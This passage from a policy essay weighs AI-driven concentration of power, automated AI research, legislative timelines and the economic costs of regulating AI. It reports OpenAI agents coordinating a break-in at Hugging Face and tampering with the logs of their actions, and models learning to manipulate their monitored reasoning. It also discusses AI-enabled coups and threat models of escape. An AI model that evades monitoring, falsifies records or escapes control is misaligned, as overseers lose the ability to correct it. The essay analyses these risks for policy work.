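This is more encouraging for the United States and Europe than Drago and Laine imply, since both would enter an AI boom as established democracies. It also suggests that a country should set up the institutions for sharing the money before most of it arrives.

Still, oil replaced only part of Norway's tax revenue, and Norwegians kept doing almost all of the country's work, including its policing. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but not that one can survive when hardly anyone's work is needed.

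Most pensioners don't work and can't strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whom employers don't need, at least while officials count the votes honestly and the police and army accept the result.

### Strikes, orders and votes

A strike works by costing the employer money. Suppose a company earns $10 million a day and its workers make a demand that would cost $100 million. If the workers can hold out for more than ten days, giving in is cheaper for the company. If AI can keep 80% of the business running, the strike costs only $2 million a day and the workers must hold out for more than 50 days, which is longer than most people's savings would last.

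Nobody has shown that AI has already weakened workers in this way. Phillips reports that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly over the past five years, but the pandemic and the rise in interest rates could also explain that. Strikes will probably become less effective first in work that AI can take over at short notice, such as customer service, and much later in nursing or construction.

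In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to soldiers and officials. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed their cooperation, and enough refusals can defeat the attempt. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed whoever was in charge, a leader would need far fewer accomplices. Amodei gives the example of a fully automated drone army carrying out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to, though he admits that this sounds like science fiction today.

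The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push autocrats to build welfare states, as happened in Oman. Drago and Laine cite their comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, another oil state. The two countries earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor. An autocrat with automated surveillance and police would have less reason to fear a revolt, and so less reason to be generous.

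People in a democracy don't need to threaten a revolt as long as elections decide who governs. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). If those results fairly reflect the public's power over the industry, voters have lost little of that power so far.

### What AI companies spend on politics

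In the same elections, two rival networks of AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its spending was meant partly to punish legislators who pushed for state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic stipulated that its donations to an affiliated nonprofit must not pay for election campaigns, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

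The spending achieved little. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In a Democratic primary in New York, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

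One election is weak evidence, though. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and much of the rest of Leading the Future's autumn money went to safe seats. Donating to a candidate who is going to win anyway may make them more willing to listen to the donor when a bill reaches committee, even though it can't change the result.

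Lobbying is steadier and less visible. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the same period. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's rise to the prospect of stricter regulation.

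These sums are small for the companies involved. Anthropic has committed $350 million to research and fellowships, about 100 times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. AI companies could therefore spend far more on lobbying than they do now if a law threatened most of their profits.

Spending totals also don't measure personal access. In May 2026, President Trump indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it, according to Gioino. But by June, Amodei had welcomed an executive order that gave the government a somewhat larger role. The economist Joseph Stiglitz told Gioino that the people promoting AI were also pushing for smaller government, which would leave the state less able to help displaced workers. He fears that economic inequality will turn into political inequality.

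### Competition and open models

Drago and Laine expect AI laboratories to collect rent from the whole economy, much as a landlord would. That requires customers to have no good alternative, but several companies sell models that are nearly as good as the best. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 55. The leading OpenAI and Google models in the comparison scored 53. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi cost half as much as Opus.

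Moonshot has since published Kimi's weights, so other companies can run the model themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best publicly available closed model reached the same score as a given open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January at four months.

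A gap this short limits what a closed laboratory can charge for ordinary work. A company that objects to a price increase can switch to a downloadable model about as good as the closed one it was using three months earlier. But the measurements leave out models that laboratories haven't released, and a three-month lead could matter much more in a race toward superintelligence. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which publishers of downloadable models mostly don't get.

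Firms also need chips to run open weights. A firm that leaves OpenAI for an open model will often rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so some of the control moves to the cloud companies. The alternatives come from a Chinese laboratory and from Amazon, and an American government worried about dependence might have concerns about both.

Competition between AI developers also does not protect wages. If rival laboratories push the price of AI down, employers can replace people more cheaply, and the gain goes to customers and the owners of other businesses. Labour's share of income could fall a long way even in an economy with twenty AI companies. Open models are a good safeguard against one firm controlling everything, but they may make it harder for workers to keep the bargaining power they have because employers need them.

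### When the remedy concentrates power

Regulation can strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain. An annual audit that cost $10 million would hardly matter to a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. Exempting small developers reduces this problem, but it doesn't help a medium-sized company that is about to cross the threshold and become a serious competitor.

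Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, is a particular danger with AI. AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, they can outbid the government for staff, and the agency may come to rely on their products for its own work. Capture can lead to strict rules as well as weak ones, since rules that only the largest companies can meet may suit those companies.

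Redistribution has a similar drawback. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if most people lived on payments financed by AI profits, the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens while they lost their leverage over the state. A basic income would keep people fed, but a government could threaten to cut it. People would be safer with a legal right to the money, or with shares in their own names, than with a payment that ministers set every year.

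Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest. If a government owned a tenth of a company that made $100 billion a year in profit, a safety rule that cut those profits by a fifth would cost the government $2 billion a year. Amodei thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very powerful AI, and wants checks on both. He compares the danger from companies to the Gilded Age and the East India Company, cases in which firms captured the state or took on some of its functions.

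### What to do early

The strongest case for acting early concerns the police and the army, because a government that already had an obedient automated force could ignore a later ban. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the country and making such weapons elsewhere answerable to courts and legislatures, perhaps through a legal panel that could switch them off. Adopting these rules now would disrupt little, because hardly any jobs, profits or public services depend on such a force, and it wouldn't require predicting how AI will affect employment.

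A tax on AI profits is harder to time. Blocking a 10% tax would be worth at most $1 billion a year to the companies if the industry made $10 billion a year. At $500 billion in profits, it would be worth $50 billion, over 600 times what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections. The public would have the same amount at stake, but this is roughly $150 per American, too little to make most people organise.

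Companies can also shift profits abroad by moving their headquarters or intellectual property, which is much easier than moving a data centre or their customers. A government could therefore tax computing or domestic sales, or agree on a minimum rate with other countries. It could start with a very low rate, so that the definitions and the collecting agency are in place before much money is involved. Raising the rate can wait, because nobody yet knows how large the profits will be, and a high tax now would discourage investment to address a problem that may never arise.

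A government pays less for shares if it buys them before a company succeeds. A tenth of a company worth $1 trillion costs $100 billion, but the same stake costs $500 billion if the company grows to $5 trillion. If the company fails, taxpayers lose money. Owning shares early also doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

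A competition authority can block a merger with one decision, but once two companies have combined their staff, data and computing, separating them may take years in court. Authorities already have the power to review mergers, so most countries need enforcement more than a new law. Authorities should look hardest at deals that join a leading AI laboratory to a chip maker or a cloud company, because open models do least to limit control over computing. Gold reports that the laboratories have begun lobbying on antitrust.

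Public computing, meaning data centres that a government owns or reserves for researchers and regulators, would let officials test models without relying on the companies' machines. These data centres take years to plan and connect to the grid, but chips age quickly, so a government that bought a huge number now might find them obsolete by the time they were needed. It would do better to secure sites and electricity early and buy most of the chips later.

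Break-ups, large basic incomes and limits on what AI systems may own can wait longer, as long as someone monitors whether governments are losing the power to impose them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how widely AI is used in lawmaking and the security forces. The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages would also be useful, and most treasuries could calculate it from records they already have.

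## Whether a race to superintelligence could make later intervention infeasible

The slow loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would leave a government years in which to notice it. Some AI researchers fear a much faster route, in which one laboratory automates its own research, pulls far ahead and escapes control before anyone has passed a law. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems are taking over AI research.
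2. This could speed up progress until it outruns legislation.
3. Laboratories use their strongest systems internally first, where outsiders see little.
4. A laboratory or state with a large lead could resist or evade the government that wanted to restrain it, or make itself indispensable to that government. It could also lose control of its own systems.
5. No competitor will slow down alone.

The argument can matter without being likely. Somebody who is 80% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should give a 33% chance that all five hold. If later intervention fails only in that case, q is 0.67, which is where the worked example switched between deploying and waiting. (The premises aren't really independent, since fast progress makes a large lead more likely.)

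### Automated AI research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

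How much work needs little supervision is probably a better measure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic data on research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. (Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have long warned about AI, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic.)

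AI agents do best at research when they have a score to improve. In April 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

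Agents did much worse on research questions that had no score to measure their progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they finished with more than half of the money unspent.

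Two papers is a tiny sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and the main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the best. Still, a second attempt at one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), its agents still needed a person to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

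AI systems do most of the programming and much of the experimenting, while people choose the research questions. Anthropic argues that this division of labour would still allow research to accelerate rapidly, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right about speed, but the people who choose the questions can also object to the results.

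### Whether progress could outrun legislation

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models.

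Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger speed-up in the research itself. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.) If growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

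Better algorithms require both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they were ten times faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times, though developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

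Whether this acceleration sustains itself depends largely on the returns to research effort, called r. This is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the simplest model, with computing power fixed, each doubling in efficiency then takes 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 28% less if r is 1.9. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer and progress slows.

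Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, then within about a year and a half of full automation, progress would reach ten times today's pace, fitting a year's worth into about five weeks.

Several constraints could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, and the estimates of r rest on limited data. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the available evidence suggests that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion. A large training run can also take three months or more. If people must still do 10% of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole process only ten times faster. Anthropic has already found that human code review slows it down. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*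 (2026) describes researchers as divided about whether an explosion is possible.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

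METR's assessment was the main reason for the change. The group's methods all give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The group's record also suggests that its forecasts are very uncertain. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that little had changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Their models had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's work. Because the group has been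 wrong in both directions, it makes sense to prepare for 2027 without relying on that date.

Legislation has taken between one and four years.

| Law | Proposed | Rules for frontier developers take effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| European Union's AI Act | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |

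The 12-month figure for California understates how long the state took, because legislators had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaking the new rules until August 2026.

A bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 at California's pace, in November 2028 at New York's and in April 2031 at Europe's. Only the California date is before OpenAI's target of March 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, all three dates would be after its arrival.

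Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2 trillion relief act within two weeks of the president's declaration of a national emergency. But that law mostly sent money through existing agencies, whereas supervising a laboratory takes specialists. An emergency law could probably stop a training run in time, but without such specialists the government would be much less able to determine whether the run was safe to resume.

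### What outsiders can see

A government can react quickly only to what it knows about. Laboratories use new models in their own research before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either cover this use inadequately or don't specify which indicators to report.

Even invited inspectors can tell the public only part of what they learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The commercial reason is understandable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from properly checking the most important recent estimate of how fast AI is improving.

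In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A government relying on the company's judgement could therefore have received the warning months late.

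Governments also depend on companies choosing to tell them about the risks of new models. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because of the model's hacking ability, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Still, laboratories find it hard to hide the general direction of their work, although outsiders probably won't know how far it has gone. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Securities law requires listed companies to disclose such risks even where there is no AI legislation. More than a thousand laboratory employees have also signed a public warning, which makes a completely secret breakthrough harder to imagine.

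### What a large lead would allow

Leads between AI developers are short when measured in months. The best open-weight model, for example, is about three months behind the best public closed one. But if progress speeds up, a rival that stays three months behind could fall much further behind in ability. At twice the old pace, three months bring as much progress as six months did before, and at ten times the pace, as much as two and a half years did.

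Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between states and companies work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, especially in hacking. People with secret access to better systems might use them to influence key decision-makers. Nobody has done either at anything near the required scale, so the evidence is an extrapolation from what AI can do in narrower tasks.

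A laboratory could become indispensable with a model far short of superintelligence. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence against other AI systems the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. If a government protects its banks and power grid with one company's model, it will hesitate to give that company an order that might weaken the model while attackers keep improving theirs.

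The most credible way for a laboratory to gain a hold over the state is for the government to let itself depend on that laboratory alone for its defences. This would require systems only somewhat better than today's, not superintelligence. The laboratory would have less leverage against a rule that stopped the training of new models but left the existing defences running.

Laboratories have already lost control of their systems on a small scale. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI could still stop them. It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that involved running code or reaching the internet.

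Catching bad intentions in a model may become harder. OpenAI's main way to do this is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning and at working without it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord worries that self-improvement could speed up capabilities relative to safety research and to deliberation within the company. If so, the people best placed to notice a problem would have less time and worse tools for doing so.

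### Whether a company will slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted society to have the option of a pause, but didn't ask for one.

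OpenAI voluntarily slowed down within weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety.

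The company also took on a lasting cost. It estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing needed to run them.

So the claim that nobody will slow down alone is false as stated, but OpenAI didn't slow down much. In mid-August its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, which suggests that the pause in training hardly interrupted its other research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed the release of some models, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

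Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic once committed to pausing if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026. It now argues that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change which laboratory leads. If the other leading developers verifiably stopped, it expects it would slow down or pause too.

Pachocki shares this worry. He believes that no laboratory has solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants governments to mandate safety standards. Yet he says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

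A company that wants to keep its place in the race can probably pause for about as long as its lead. With a three-month lead, it could pause for two weeks, as OpenAI did, or for the six weeks Anthropic chose in November. A government that needed a year to write rules could not rely on voluntary pauses unless the companies were willing to fall behind.

### Computers, courts and slow adoption

Frontier AI depends on enormous data centres in known places. One that draws a gigawatt uses as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes, so its owner can hardly build it unnoticed. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms, because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it. Few companies can supply the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands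 makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

A laboratory's automated researchers run on the same chips as its products, so officials could stop both by cutting the power to its data centres. No government could stop a company's human scientists this way. This is the best reason to doubt that a domestic laboratory could defy the state.

However, the advantage shrinks as software improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching some dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today and that the number falls by two-thirds every year. After four years, about 1,200 chips would be enough, and many more organisations could own that many. If progress became ten times faster, the same drop would take less than five months. Officials could still shut down the largest sites, but smaller sites could also reach the dangerous capability.

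Governments also have courts, police and armies, which AI companies lack despite their money and lawyers. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*). The designation concerned what the government buys, not what Anthropic may train, but it suggests that an administration willing to confront a leading laboratory needn't wait for Congress to pass a law. Such an administration might still confront the wrong laboratory or act for the wrong reason.

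A different objection is that powerful AI may change society slowly even if laboratories develop it quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving fast. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of society's transformation more than progress in AI will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They would rather reform the trials than accept the delay, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

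If they are right, a remarkable model in a laboratory would not put millions of people out of work the following month. Firms would first have to reorganise around it, and a government could watch this happen and respond. Slow adoption would also give a country longer to avoid depending on a single company.

But a laboratory that is automating its own research has already adopted the technology, and a system that breaks into computers can do so whether or not its victims have reorganised to use AI. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect that governments will have time for labour measures, but a much weaker one to expect that they will have time to deal with a loss of control, and legislatures and regulators are also slow.

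When three good suppliers compete closely, a government can restrain one and buy from the others, so no company can easily dictate terms. But close competition also gives each company more reason to fear losing its place during a pause. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe even the weights, of a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future. Such a theft would prevent an American monopoly but put a very capable system where American law doesn't apply.

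### Four ways for later intervention to fail

An intervention can be illegal, unaffordable, unenforceable abroad or physically impossible, and the evidence for these differs a great deal.

Officials who see a dangerous training run may have no legal power to stop it. This is quite plausible in the next few years, given how long AI laws have taken. But it is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a legislature can grant the power in advance and attach conditions to its use. An AI company might lobby hard against such a law, though the industry's political spending in 2026 achieved little.

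Intervention could become infeasible even if the government still had the power to intervene, because using that power would do more harm than good. This could happen without an intelligence explosion if banks, hospitals and cyber defences came to rely on a few models. It gets more likely the longer a government waits, and officials might not notice until they tried to act.

Governments already can't enforce their AI rules abroad. The United States can't send inspectors into a Chinese laboratory, and export controls on chips can slow a foreign laboratory but can't shut it down. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and arms-control agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty drew on decades of work on verification and trust.

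How much the race with China matters depends on the danger. A domestic rule addresses the danger that an American company will overpower the American government, whatever China does. But if the danger is that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, a domestic rule may only change who loses control.

There is little evidence that governments will soon be physically unable to intervene against a domestic laboratory. As long as the best models need huge data centres, somebody can disconnect them. To prevent that, an AI system would have to keep running on computers that nobody could find or reach, or its owner would need armed force to match the state's. Neither is the case today. OpenAI's agents caused trouble, but they were still running on machines that the company could control.

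Published weights are the exception because nobody can recall them. Downloadable models currently trail comparable closed models by about three months. A government that waits for a new capability to do visible harm therefore has about three months from the closed model's release to restrict the capability before anyone can download a comparable model.

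## What abrupt regulation would cost economies that depend on AI

A government with the legal power to restrict AI may still decide that using it would do too much damage. The case against sudden rules is that companies and countries depend on AI in ways that nobody can undo in a few weeks. Companies have borrowed to build data centres and must repay the money whether or not they may use the buildings. Employers who handed their customer service to AI no longer have the staff who used to do it. Taiwan and South Korea sell the chips, and firms in many countries run their software on models made abroad. An overnight rule could hurt all of them at once, and each loss could make the others worse. For example, a bank that is losing money on data-centre loans will be less willing to lend to a firm that suddenly has to hire.

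### Investment that somebody has to repay

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The spending is spread over many years, so comparing the total with one year's national income would be misleading. A lease is much harder to get out of than a spending plan. If a rule made a data centre useless three years into a 30-year lease, the tenant would still owe 27 years of rent.

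Smaller companies that borrow heavily are in more danger than these five. The usual example is CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In early November, before any government had imposed restrictions, lenders were so worried about default that insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost about $1.27 million a year, based on the record price in The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

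The effect on national output depends on whether AI investment stops growing or collapses. American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, with AI as a big driver, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute estimates AI's contribution at a little over one percentage point, which is a reasonable starting point. Suppose AI investment equals 3% of American output and grows by a third every year (both numbers are invented), which would add one point to growth. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts American growth of 2.3% in 2027, supported partly by technology investment, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). If a rule froze AI investment, growth would fall to 1.3%. If it halved AI investment, output would shrink by 0.2%, even before laid-off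 builders and worried shareholders spent less.

Imports make this less severe for the United States. When an American company cancels an order for servers made in Taiwan, most of the lost output is Taiwanese.

The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) refers to a scenario in which AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens. This would lower global growth by 0.4 points, reducing this year's forecast from 3.1% to 2.7%. The IMF estimates that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has lowered growth this year by slightly less, about 0.3 points, after other oil supplies made up for some of the loss.

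The scenario dates from October 2025, and companies have since committed far more money to AI, so the same fall in share prices would probably do more damage now. The fall in the scenario also comes from investors' disappointment rather than a new law. If investors lose faith because AI isn't useful, its customers lose little. A law that banned useful systems would hurt both investors and customers, while a law that only slowed construction might do less harm than the scenario implies.

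Investment could also fall even if regulators do nothing. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that stronger competition between AI companies could reduce their expected profits and set off an abrupt correction, even if AI makes workers more productive. If some AI investment is excessive, a rule that slowed it early might make a later crash smaller. But a government that passed a strict law shortly before such a crash would get the blame for all of it.

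### The fall in technology shares after the midterms

In November 2026, investors gave a rough idea of how they would react to a crackdown on AI. On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress and many governorships, and some of the winners had promised to resist new data centres. Two days later, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100, which covers its biggest companies, fell 6.4% and lost $2.5 trillion in value. These figures imply that about a hundred companies had been worth $39 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

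Other reports put the loss at more than $2 trillion (NPR) or $3 trillion (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). News reports mostly blamed fear of regulation, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. Investors knew on 4 November that the Democrats had won, and that day the Nasdaq rose 1.44% and Microsoft 6.68% (Subhani, 2026, *Democrats’ midterm sweep puts AI boom to the test*). Perhaps investors needed a day to consider what the governors might do. But the Nasdaq had been falling since its record on 6 October, and analysts also pointed to high share prices, higher interest rates, and doubts about whether spending on AI would ever pay off.

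No law had changed either. Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the new Congress would not sit until January and that President Trump could veto its bills. So we can't use the fall to estimate what an actual rule would cost.

The differences between companies are more informative than the total. The chip maker AMD fell 17%, Nvidia 9% and CoreWeave 10%, but Amazon and Alphabet, which already own enormous data centres, fell only 2.2% each. This is consistent with investors expecting governments to restrict new construction but leave existing computers alone. A company that already has data centres might even charge more if its rivals couldn't build any.

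Most of the loss was also brief. By 11 November the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, had nearly made up the previous week's fall, according to AP's *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026). CoreWeave rose 24.7% that day after reporting a smaller loss than analysts expected. A lasting fall would be more serious, because many Americans own AI shares through their pensions. If people cut their spending by three cents for every dollar of wealth they lose, a permanent loss of $2.5 trillion would reduce spending by $75 billion a year, or about 0.25% of American output. That would be painful, but much smaller than the loss in share value. Poorer households would lose little directly because they own few shares.

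The restrictions that investors seemed to fear would take effect slowly. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected for 2028 at risk. Bernard Yaros of Oxford Economics told Subhani that near-term investment should hold up. He saw state and local governments as the greater risk, since they control permits, electricity rates and access to the grid, but he thought they had strong reasons not to go too far, because data centres bring tax revenue and construction jobs. A freeze on permits gives everyone else some notice, since builders can finish projects that already have permits.

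### Firms that have let the old staff go

Share prices can recover in a week, but a firm that has reorganised its work around AI can't reverse the change so quickly. Suppose an insurer has cut its claims staff from 100 people to 20, with AI doing the rest of the work, and a court then bans the AI system overnight. If the insurer can recruit and train ten people a month, it is short of 80 people in the first month, 70 in the second, and so on down to 10 in the eighth. By the end of that month it has fallen behind by 360 person-months of work, more than three and a half months of the department's normal output, and customers have had to wait longer for their money.

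The example assumes that trained people are available. They might not be if every insurer were recruiting at once, or if employers had hired few beginners over the previous five years, as they seem to be doing in the occupations most exposed to AI. A ban would then create vacancies for experienced claims handlers, but too few people would have been trained to fill them. This dependence on AI builds up even when unemployment is low, and no official statistic measures it.

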